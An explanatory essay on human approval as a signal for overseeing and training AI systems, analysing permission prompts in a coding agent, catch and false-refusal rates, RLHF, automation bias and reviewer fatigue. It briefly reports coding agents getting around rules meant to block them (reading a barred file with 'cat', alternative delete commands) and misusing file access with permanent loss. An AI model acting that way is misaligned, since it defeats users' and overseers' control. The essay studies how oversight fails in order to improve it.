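# Human approval as feedback for overseeing and training AI systems

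## What is an approval signal, and what would make it valid?

An approval signal is anything a person does, or leaves undone, that others read as acceptance of what an AI system did or proposes to do. Some approval signals are deliberate, as when a doctor signs off on a diagnosis that a machine suggested or a paid rater picks the better of two answers. Others are by-products of ordinary use, such as copying a paragraph out of a chat window or carrying on. Companies and regulators rely on these signals to keep AI systems under human control, and developers train models on them. How well a signal can support these uses depends on what it measures, which varies a good deal even within one working session.

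A developer might ask Claude Code to fix a fault in a web shop's checkout. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, reads and changes a project's files and runs commands on her machine. It drafts a plan, and she accepts it with the option "Yes, manually approve edits". The agent then asks to install a package, showing the command and the question "Do you want to proceed?", and she presses Yes. When it asks to run the test suite with `npm test`, she chooses "Yes, and don't ask again". The tests pass. She copies the agent's summary into a message to her colleagues, types "thanks" and closes the window.

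When she accepted the plan, she was judging an approach, because no code existed yet. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the way she accepted it also set how often the program would ask her from then on. The option beside hers would have accepted the same plan but handed most later checks to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks actions. Her "Yes" to the install let one command run once. "Don't ask again" was a decision about commands she had not yet seen, because the program saves a rule that matches the text of a command and applies in all future sessions in that repository, as Anthropic documents. What `npm test` does depends on a script in the project, which can change while the text of the command stays the same. She copied the summary, so it was of some use to her, but her "thanks" may have been only politeness. No one asked her whether the checkout now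 works.

People use approvals to permit an action, check that it is right, settle who is responsible for it, or supply a label from which a model learns. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces three of these four uses to separate traditions, whose roles now fall to one person at a keyboard. In aviation the human is there to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential acts, and in machine learning to provide data. All three roles also carry responsibility, and Mitchell et al. note that consulting firms recommend human oversight partly so that someone can be held accountable.

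The difference between permission and checking is the sharpest. By pressing Yes, the developer permits the install, even if she read none of the request. (Whether an unread Yes amounts to consent depends on what she knew and what choice she had.) But her Yes doesn't make the package safe. It is at best evidence of safety, and good evidence only if she would have pressed No to a malicious package. As a record of responsibility, the click shows who pressed the key but not whether she could have known better. It is even weaker as a training label, because it doesn't distinguish commands people accept because they are harmless from those they accept because they are tired after dozens of requests.

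Whether an approval is valid depends on what someone takes it to measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which deals with benchmarks for language models, a valid test is one that measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) follows an older formulation from psychology, in which a measure is valid to the degree that it supports appropriate inferences about an underlying attribute. The second definition suits approvals better because it attaches validity to the inference. For example, a log entry showing that a person approved an action supports the inference that she permitted it, but may not support the inference that the action was safe.

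The same guidelines describe two ways a measure can fail, and both apply to approvals. A measure can cover too little of what it is meant to capture, as when a reviewer sees a command's text but not its effects. It can also vary for unrelated reasons, as when a reviewer approves a mistaken answer because it is fluent.

Users accept 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39 percent of its plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither rate establishes how carefully users read. Anthropic, which was arguing for replacing the prompts with its classifier, takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users click by reflex. That may well be right, but most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic grants, and a user who read safe commands carefully would also approve nearly all of them. The 39 percent doesn't prove careful reading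 either, since users can reject a sound plan because they changed their mind.

### Catch rate and false-refusal rate

Distinguishing a careful reviewer from one who approves by reflex requires two numbers instead of the approval rate. The catch rate, h, is the share of bad items the reviewer refuses, and the false-refusal rate, f, is the share of good items refused.

| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves |
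|---|---|---|
| Item is bad | h (caught) | 1 − h (missed) |
| Item is good | f (refused by mistake) | 1 − f (rightly approved) |

Suppose 10,000 requests include 300 bad ones. A perfect reviewer refuses all 300 bad requests and no good ones, so h is 100 percent, f is 0 and the approval rate is 97 percent. A second reviewer pays no attention and refuses 3 percent of requests at random. He refuses 9 of the bad requests and 291 of the good ones, so h and f are both 3 percent, and his approval rate is also 97 percent.

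The second reviewer's answers carry no information, and a line of algebra shows why. Write the odds that an item is bad as the number of bad items over the number of good ones. Bayes' rule then gives the odds once the reviewer has answered:

odds after an approval = odds before × (1 − h) / (1 − f)

odds after a refusal = odds before × h / f

When h equals f, both fractions are 1 and the odds do not change. In the limiting case, a user approves everything, so h and f are both zero and there are no refusals to interpret.

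A reviewer who catches half of the bad requests and wrongly refuses 2 percent of the good ones will refuse 150 bad requests and 194 good ones. A request she refuses therefore has a 44 percent chance of being bad, up from 3 percent. Among the 9,656 she approves, 150 are bad, or about 1.6 percent. Her refusals are much more informative than her approvals, which only halve a risk that was already small. This imbalance is common where bad items are rare, and it is awkward for anyone who has mostly approvals to work with.

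A high h shows little without f, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, h was 13.6 percent for a planted dangerous command, and interpreting that figure also requires f. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well a person can tell bad items from good) from response bias (how readily the person reports a fault). *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models acting as overseers. It counts rejecting an error as a hit and rejecting a correct answer as a false alarm, so its hit rate is h and its false alarm rate is f.

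In the standard model, sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. When h equals f, d′ is zero and the detector cannot distinguish signal from noise (*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, 2019). The reviewer with h at 50 percent and f at 2 percent has a d′ of about 2. If her employer tells her to be stricter, she might move to an h of 85 percent and an f of 16 percent. She would then refuse more bad requests and more good ones, but her d′ would still be about 2, so she would be no better at telling them apart. Her employer may still prefer the change if a missed error does far more harm than a needless refusal.

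Someone also has to decide what "bad" means before either rate can be measured. Langer and colleagues point out that measuring how well people detect unfair outputs requires first choosing a standard of fairness. The same is true of commands. A developer may be good at spotting a command that would delete her files and hopeless at spotting a package with a licence her company forbids. Her click then has a fairly high h for the first fault, but an h no higher than its f for the second.

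### Common signals compared

Few approval signals have measured values of h and f. For the rest, three facts about how the signal arose give a rough idea of what values to expect.

The validity of an approval signal depends partly on whether the person meant it as feedback. Intention helps, but it can also distort the signal. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reviews earlier studies which found that annotators often change their answers when they believe a system will learn from them, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach the system a norm they think it should have.

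Validity also depends on what the person could see. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists accessible, observable and timely cues as a precondition for monitoring. A reviewer who has no access to the relevant cue has an h equal to f, even if their judgment is excellent.

Refusing is also less convenient than approving. In Claude Code, Yes takes one key and no explanation. A bare No to a prompt in the main conversation stops the agent's turn, while a No with a typed comment gives the agent a reason and lets it continue working. This small difference recurs at every prompt.

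The table describes typical cases, and products differ in the details.

| Signal | Meant as feedback? | What the person could see | What it cost to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission click | As an answer to a request, seldom as a verdict on quality | One command and a short description | An interruption, or the typing of a reason |
| Plan approval | Yes, on the approach | A written plan, before any result exists | Another round of planning |
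| Professional sign-off | As a formal decision | The case file and the system's recommendation | Time, and often a written justification |
| Paired comparison | Yes | Two answers side by side, often without the means to check them | Little to reject one answer; often no way to reject both |
| Thumbs-up | Yes | The whole answer, but not yet its consequences | Nothing; most people can ignore the button |
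| Edit | No | The output, and whatever the person noticed in it | The work of editing; leaving a fault alone is cheaper |
| Copy | No | The answer on the screen | Nothing |
| Thanks | No, usually courtesy | Anything from the full result to a summary | Nothing, beyond seeming curt |
| Silence | No | Possibly nothing, if the person never looked | The effort of noticing a fault and objecting |

The passive signals attract developers because users don't have to stop work to give them, but a missing signal is hard to interpret. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write a copy as Y = Y\* × T, where Y\* is 1 if the user is satisfied and T is 1 if the user acts on it. A copy requires both, so a missing copy can come from a user who disliked the answer or from one who liked it but didn't copy it. They add that people often copy a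 good answer to a factual question but rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation.

Suppose that users copy 2 percent of the good answers in casual conversation and none of the bad ones. If a developer reads every uncopied answer as a refusal, all of the bad answers count as refused (h = 100 percent), but so do 98 percent of the good ones (f = 98 percent). A missing copy therefore carries almost no information, while a copy proves that the user was satisfied. That proof depends on the assumption that nobody copies bad answers, and a user may well copy faulty code to show a colleague what went wrong. With permission clicks, refusals tend to be informative and approvals nearly uninformative.

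### From judgments to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual method for turning human judgments into model behaviour. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, or rate answers one at a time. Developers then train a separate model, the reward model, to predict those judgments, so that it can score answers no person has seen. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, often with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. The scores in this last stage come from the reward model rather than from people, so anything that swayed the original raters, such as a confident tone, can keep shaping the language model after they have stopped rating. Wang and colleagues count ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek among the systems built this way.

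Mitchell and colleagues see a particular danger in using judgments from approval steps as training feedback. If a tired overseer accepts a rationale because it reads well, and the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours rationales that read well and makes the next quick approval more likely. This is an argument about incentives, and they have not measured the effect in a deployed system. The argument requires only that overseers can approve actions that are wrong or that they have not scrutinised well.

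Many ratings have no answer key from which to compute h and f. If a rater prefers the warmer of two replies, nobody can show that she was wrong, so the validity of her rating depends on whether she had a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that raters often have none. Survey researchers have known for decades that people with no settled opinion will produce an answer when they have to give one. Their main test is consistency, because a real preference should stay the same when the question is repeated, reworded or reordered. When they dropped the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts. This large shift shows how much the verdict depends on who is counted, but not which verdict is correct. They also expect preferences to be stable where one answer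 is plainly better. They acknowledge that consistent raters may still be judging different things. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive" will both pass every retest, and the developer will average their scores as though they had answered the same question.

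## How often do people catch errors when they approve?

Approval errors are easier to measure in permission requests than in preference ratings. An experimenter can plant a plainly dangerous command and count how many people refuse it, but nobody can prove that a rater was wrong to prefer the warmer of two replies. In 2026, Anthropic ran a planted-command test through a research vendor on 1,053 paid testers, and 143 of them refused the command.

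### A planted dangerous command

The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the answer. Only the displayed text changed, so pressing Yes did no damage. Testers refused 143 times, which gives an h of 13.6 percent, with a margin of error of about two percentage points.

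Anthropic reports that its classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed. Together, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6 percent, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. Testers also did worse on the 116 commands the classifier missed than they did overall, refusing about 5 percent. Perhaps the danger in those commands was harder for both people and the classifier to detect.

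Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The drop may not be due to approval fatigue alone, though that is the obvious explanation. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points rather than the same people as they tired. Those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been fast clickers from the start, which would explain some of the drop. They had also seen 50 harmless prompts in a row, which would give even an alert person reason to expect another.

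It is hard to say whether developers at work would do better. A developer whose own database is at risk would presumably look harder than the testers, who had no project to lose. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. Their expertise is also uncertain, and it matters because someone who doesn't know what a command does can't recognise it as dangerous, however closely they read. Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in the caption of its chart, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog.

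Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that contains the classifier. Its post doesn't list the planted commands. None of this makes the 13.6 percent figure wrong, but an independent replication would be very useful. The figure also describes average behaviour in one setting, and a careful reviewer may do far better. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, warned that the classifier was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" on high-stakes infrastructure.

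Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 percent of those under the classifier. But users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and the comparison leaves out sessions that weren't flagged. The results confirm that harmful actions get through manual approval in practice, but they don't show what share of harmful actions people stop.

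### What an approval rate leaves out

Users accepted 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts according to Anthropic's post of March 2026, and 97 percent according to its post of August. We can't tell from these rates alone whether users became less attentive, the agent proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of commands that trigger a prompt changed as users saved standing permissions.

The reason is arithmetic. If p is the share of requests that are dangerous, then:

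refusal rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous. The first term can't exceed 0.1 percent, even if the reviewer catches every dangerous command. If the refusal rate is 3 percent, f must therefore be close to 3 percent, but h could be almost anything. Most of those refusals are of safe commands that the user didn't want for some other reason, for example because they had thought of a better way to do the job.

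The same formula applies to the gap between users' refusal rates for plans (39 percent) and permission requests (3 percent). Anthropic infers that users scrutinise plans more, but the share of plans that a user has some reason to reject is also much larger than the share of commands that are dangerous. A developer who read both with equal care would still reject plans far more often.

Hospital records contain the same ambiguity, with more detail about what the reviewers did. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI tool for finding pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. Their data cover 117,063 scans, a little over half of them from after the tool arrived. Radiologists at first rejected about 30 percent of the tool's flags, but by the second year they rejected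 about 12 percent. They may have learned from later outcomes that the flags were usually right, they may have stopped checking, or they may have feared liability for overruling a correct alert. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues give all three explanations and do not choose among them.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues could also see how often each radiologist moved the pointer over the image that had triggered an alert. Radiologists who did this for about 8 percent of alerts and those who did it for about 45 percent both agreed with the tool's positive findings 81 percent of the time. The researchers interpret the first group as bypassing the tool and the second as checking its findings. If so, two quite different ways of working produced the same agreement rate.

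### What one approval is worth

We can use h in Bayes' rule to calculate the risk that remains after an approval. The calculation also needs f, which is unknown for the testers, but the 3 percent refusal rate in real use suggests it is about 0.03. If 1,000 of a million commands are dangerous, users with an h of 0.136 refuse 136 of them and approve 864. With an f of 0.03, they also refuse 29,970 safe commands and approve 969,030.

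risk after an approval = 864 / (864 + 969,030) = 0.89 per 1,000

risk after a refusal = 136 / (136 + 29,970) = 0.45 percent

The risk was 1 per 1,000 before anyone answered, and an approval lowers it by about a tenth. The table shows the same calculation with the catch rate from late in the testers' sessions and with an h of 0.8, which represents a careful reviewer.

| Catch rate h | Dangerous commands per 1,000 approved | Share of refused commands that are dangerous | Safe commands refused for each dangerous one caught |
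|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.17% | about 600 |
| 0.136 | 0.89 | 0.45% | about 220 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 | 2.6% | about 37 |

A developer who answers 100 prompts a day would see a dangerous command about once every ten working days. She would approve one every eleven or twelve working days if h were 0.136, and one every fifty if h were 0.8.

Even the careful reviewer refuses 37 safe commands for every dangerous one, so an auditor searching her refusals for dangerous behaviour would find mostly false alarms. This result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If one command in 100 were dangerous, 4.4 percent of refusals at an h of 0.136 would be of dangerous commands, instead of 0.45 percent. Approvals at that h would be about as informative as before, because each one multiplies the odds of danger by 0.89 whatever the base rate.

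### Long sessions and rare targets

Psychologists have studied the decline of attention in monotonous work since Norman Mackworth's 1948 experiments, in which people watching for brief signals detected fewer over time. Klein and Feltmate (2025) review later research in *The vigilance decrement*. Since the early 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to test whether observers lose sensitivity or become less willing to report a signal. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) point out in *Beyond detection rate* that a detection rate alone can't separate the two, and many laboratory tasks produce too few false alarms to show which has changed. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes recent arguments that much of the decline is a change in willingness to report.

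Anthropic's result fits both readings. The share of dangerous commands that testers refused (h) fell from 17 to 5 percent, but the share of safe commands they refused (f) is missing. If f stayed at 3 percent throughout, then d′, the measure of sensitivity, dropped from 0.93 to 0.24, and testers almost lost the ability to distinguish dangerous commands from safe ones. If f fell from 3 to 0.5 percent, d′ stayed at 0.93, and testers were as good at spotting danger as before but less willing to stop the agent. The two cases call for different remedies, and a count of the safe commands that testers refused, early and late, would show which one applies.

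Hospital data offer little support for the idea that people reject less when they are tired. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists rejected 18.5 percent of the tool's positive findings on day shifts and 15.4 percent at night, a difference that could be due to chance. However, these rates don't measure how many of the tool's errors the radiologists caught, and working a night shift differs from answering a fiftieth approval prompt in a row.

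Unlike Mackworth's signals, a permission prompt also stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction for cancer screening, where the image remains in view until the reader moves on. Screening is difficult because the target is so rarely present. In North America, three or four of every 1,000 women screened are likely to have breast cancer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts the frequency of targets in cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1 percent.

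People miss more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a mock baggage-screening experiment in which lowering the share of bags with a target from 50 percent to 1 percent raised the miss rate fourfold. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained searchers can miss 40 percent or more of targets when targets appear in 10 percent of trials or fewer.

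Experts also miss more when what they're looking for is rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of an urban hospital's screening service, over nine months so that cancer stayed about as rare as before. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a test session where half of the cases had cancer. Readers in the clinic missed a much higher percentage of the same cancers. Harder cases can't explain the difference, because the images were the same, but clinical work and a test session differ in more than the frequency of cancer.

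*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports an experiment that found no such effect. Even novices missed rare lesions no more often than common ones, though the paper suggests that the task may have been too easy. A plainly dangerous command is also easy to recognise for someone who reads it and knows what it does, but the testers approved 86 percent of such commands. Recognising the danger may therefore matter less here than whether anyone reads the text at all.

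Testers who reached the planted command had seen only harmless prompts until then, as far as they knew. Most developers are in the same position on most days. If the effect of rarity carries over from images to commands, making agents safer will also make users worse at catching the dangerous commands that remain.

### When the machine has already suggested an answer

People approving a system's proposal are subject to automation bias, unlike the searchers in the experiments on rare targets, who were given no suggested answer. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging reports, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

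| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These accuracies give rough values for h and f. A reader who doesn't follow a correct suggestion has refused a good item, so f was about 20 percent for the inexperienced readers and 18 percent for the very experienced. A reader who chooses the right category despite a wrong suggestion has refused a bad item. The right-hand column is therefore a minimum for h, since some readers may have refused the suggestion and then chosen another wrong category. For the inexperienced readers, that minimum equals f, so unless they often replaced one wrong category with another, their agreement was almost no evidence of whether the suggestion was correct. The very experienced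 readers' agreement was informative, but they still chose a wrong category in more than half of the cases with a bad suggestion.

Dratsch and colleagues compared different mammograms with each other, whereas Taib, Partridge and colleagues at the University of Nottingham had the same readers look at the same cases with and without help. For *Automation bias in action*, they recruited ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, and tracked their eyes. The readers first worked unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a news report on the study as published in July 2026, median sensitivity on the cancers that the tool had failed to mark fell from 71 percent without the tool to 39 percent with it.

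They also looked at those images slightly less, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. That difference is very small compared with the 32-point fall in sensitivity, which suggests that people can look at a fault and still accept the machine's failure to flag it.

False alarms had the opposite effect. When the tool marked something suspicious in healthy cases, readers correctly cleared 39 percent of them, compared with 21 percent unaided. In one of these cases the tool had given its marks scores of 10 and 35 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured readers who would otherwise have worried. People may be better at dismissing a machine's false alarms than at noticing what it has missed. This is discouraging for permission prompts, where the reviewer has to notice a danger that the agent hasn't pointed out.

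Neither experiment shows that AI support makes radiologists worse overall. A study published in the journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) found that such support improved their accuracy in detecting breast cancer. An average gain is compatible with a low catch rate on the tool's mistakes, because the average includes all the cases in which the tool is right. If a tool missed one cancer in ten, a gain of 3.6 percentage points on the other nine would make up for a 32-point loss on the tenth. The tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the Nottingham test set, so the set is well designed for studying the tool's errors but is a poor guide to its net effect.

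### When people overrule the machine

The best-known evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from Northwell Health, a New York hospital network whose researchers examined 32,501 scans for pulmonary embolism and published the results in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* cites the study to show that the value of oversight lies in rare, hard cases. Iversen's *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (2026) reports that radiologists and the AI tool agreed on 97.8 percent of the scans. Specialists then reviewed the disagreements and sided with the radiologist in 88.7 percent of them. Fifteen percent of all confirmed clots were found by the radiologists but missed by the tool.

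The radiologists were right in about 630 of roughly 700 disagreements and wrong in about 80, which is strong evidence that their refusals deserved trust. The 80 mistaken refusals, out of some 32,000 scans, give an f of about 0.25%, which is excellent.

However, h can't be estimated from this study. The specialists reviewed only the scans on which the radiologist and the tool disagreed, so they could not find errors that both made, and every known error of the tool is one that a radiologist rejected. If the radiologist and the tool made the same mistake on another 2 percent of the agreed scans, the radiologists would have caught only half of the tool's errors, but the published figures would be the same. The reported sensitivity of 99.2 percent for radiologists who had seen the tool's output has the same weakness if it is based on the same review.

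Shlomit Goldberg-Stein, the study's lead researcher, presented an earlier analysis in 2024 and cautioned that it was not a study of diagnostic accuracy (Carey, 2024, *Clinical utility study confirms need for strong AI oversight*). It also couldn't fully measure how far the tool had influenced the radiologists, because they had seen the tool's result. In that analysis, which covered the same number of scans, reviewers sided with the radiologist in 77 percent of disagreements, compared with 88.7 percent in the later one. Both figures favour the radiologists, but the gap is a reminder that the reviewers' decisions, which were treated as the correct answers, were also human judgments.

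Other hospitals have had different results. *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy* compared radiologists' reports with an AI tool's output for 3,316 patients with suspected clots. Experts re-examined the discrepancies and found that the radiologists had missed 60 clots and the tool 23. The radiologists had also reported 9 clots that weren't there, and the tool 2. On these numbers, the tool was right in roughly seven of every ten disagreements. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues looked at patients who had another scan within 30 days. When a radiologist had diagnosed a clot despite a negative result from the tool, both the radiologist and the tool found no clot in 54 percent of the later scans. The first diagnosis may have been mistaken, or treatment may have cleared the clot.

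The effect of overruling a machine depends on whether the person or the machine is better at the task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination did better than people alone where people were stronger than the AI, and worse than the AI alone where the AI was stronger.

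Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the data. Across 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. For the 171 effects where experimenters had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The experiments vary enormously, and many involve writing or creating something rather than approving it. Vaccaro and colleagues also checked only 30 papers by hand at each automated step. But the new result is in the same direction as the earlier one and comes from almost entirely different studies.

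A short calculation shows how a reviewer can lower accuracy without being careless. Suppose that refusing a wrong answer always corrects it and refusing a right answer always spoils it. Review then raises accuracy by p × h and lowers it by (1 − p) × f, so it helps only if:

h / f > (1 − p) / p

For a reviewer to do more good than harm, h must be more than nine times f when the machine is wrong one time in ten, and more than 999 times f when it is wrong one time in 1,000. As the machine improves, a reviewer whose skill stays the same will eventually do more harm than good.

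This conclusion doesn't apply to permission prompts, because approving a dangerous command can do far more harm than refusing a safe one. Suppose that a needless refusal wastes a minute and an approval takes three seconds. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, h is 0.136 and f is 0.03, catching one dangerous command takes about 7,350 prompts and 220 needless refusals, or roughly ten hours of people's time. That time is worth spending to protect a production database, but not a scratch folder. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each prompt and reaches an h of 0.8 with the same f needs only about four hours for each dangerous command caught.

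## What must be in place for an approval step to catch errors?

Extra seconds of reading raise the catch rate only if the prompt contains something to find and a refusal changes what happens next. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out what an overseer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and they argue that a person is effective at it if and only if she meets four conditions:

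- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and what would avert it.
- Self-control: she can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving other people's interests due weight.

All four conditions can be met to varying degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't settle how much of each is enough. Someone watching a factory robot may need only a stop button, while an admissions officer needs to be able to override a recommendation.

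These conditions describe a reviewer and her situation. Langer and colleagues, who treat oversight as signal detection, describe her results. The two accounts fit together fairly well. Missing facts and fatigue can lower her sensitivity, and the wrong intentions lead her to approve faults she has seen. But signal detection has no place for causal power, because a reviewer can have excellent judgment and a No button that does nothing. Leaving aside refusals for unrelated reasons:

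share of bad items stopped = share noticed × share of those refused × share of refusals that take effect

h is the product of the first two factors. If a reviewer notices 80 percent of bad items, refuses 90 percent of those, and 90 percent of her refusals take effect, she stops about 65 percent of bad items. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) calls oversight effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, which requires all three factors.

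Suppose the developer repairing her web shop's checkout now sees a prompt that shows the command `python3 setup.py` and lets her approve or reject it. The command runs a script that came with a package, usually to install it.

### Power to change the outcome

Her No stops the command, so it is not what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", such as a broken stop button. But it doesn't rule out other commands with the same effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. Some agents got around rules meant to stop them. When a rule barred the built-in tool for reading a file, an agent could read the same file with the shell command `cat`. A ban on `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, leaves several other ways to delete them. These cases involved automatic rules, but a person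 who refuses one command faces the same difficulty if the agent then proposes another that does the same thing.

The approver must also be asked in time, because some errors, such as leaking a password, can't be undone. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered, 40 percent involved permanent loss.

### Access to the facts

To catch errors, an approver needs to know what an action will do. The prompt for `python3 setup.py` shows the command but not its effect, which depends on what the script contains. Zhong and colleagues use this command, from one of their reports, to show that a routine-looking approval can authorise arbitrary code. The script might only install the package, or it might also copy the developer's private keys. She can't tell which from the prompt, however carefully she reads it. She could open the script, but it may call other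 scripts, and few people would trace them all for an ordinary installation.

Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically, for instance by switching the prompts off. In 31, the prompts were uninformative, and some reports involved both problems. The more common failure was therefore that nobody reviewed the action, although Zhong and colleagues argue that users stop reviewing because the prompts are frequent and uninformative.

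These counts don't measure how often prompts fail, because people would rarely file a report when a prompt led them to stop a bad command. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026, and 205 of the 290 are issues filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Only 158 describe confirmed harm, while the others describe a demonstrated attack or a weakness. Zhong and colleagues labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output.

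Having an AI system explain its recommendations may not help people judge them, although Sterz and colleagues list explanations among the things that can improve epistemic access. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 evaluators who screened 48 entries to a competition for social innovations. Some worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues found that the rationales made evaluators rely more on the AI and did not strengthen their own judgment. In a later version of the study, quoted by the trade publication iStart in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, recommendations alone improved the quality of decisions but recommendations with explanations did not.

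If an explanation makes people accept more of everything, they reject fewer good proposals (lower f) but also catch fewer bad ones (lower h). Screening competition entries differs considerably from approving commands, and the right answer is more debatable in screening. But an agent's description of its own command has a similar weakness. It can be fluent and wrong, and the reviewer reads it because she can't see the command's effect for herself.

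### Attention and workload

A reviewer who knows what to look for can still be unable to stay attentive. Sterz and colleagues treat this as a failure of self-control, and give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that anyone's mind would wander. The developer may well read `python3 setup.py` if it is her third approval prompt of the day, but perhaps not if it is her three hundredth.

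This creates a problem for whoever decides how many actions need approval. Asking about more of them gives the reviewer more chances to catch a dangerous one, but also tires her. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated the trade-off with a reviewer whose reliability r falls as the number of reviews ℓ grows:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, and C is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before tiring. If C is 25, r is 1 for the first 25 reviews. The 45th review is 20 over capacity, so r = 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6. By the 65th review, r has fallen to 0.2, where it stays.

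Turan applied this formula to 125 actions, 83 of which carried a label saying that they needed approval or should be blocked. A language model or a set of fixed rules scored each action for risk. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer and the rest ran without review. Varying the threshold gave these results:

| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions escalated at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through at that threshold | Dangerous actions let through when everything was escalated |
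|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, escalating all 125 actions let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 80 of them (64 percent) let 42 percent through. The reviewer handles the last 61 actions at the minimum reliability of 0.2 when she receives all 125, but only the last 16 when she receives 80.

The result also depends on the order of the queue. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches one dangerous action in five, so an extra review at the end of the day can only help. The harm comes from safe actions that arrive before dangerous ones and use up her attention. If she could review the riskiest requests first, escalating everything would be harmless. She can't do that with a coding agent, because its commands arrive in the order the work requires.

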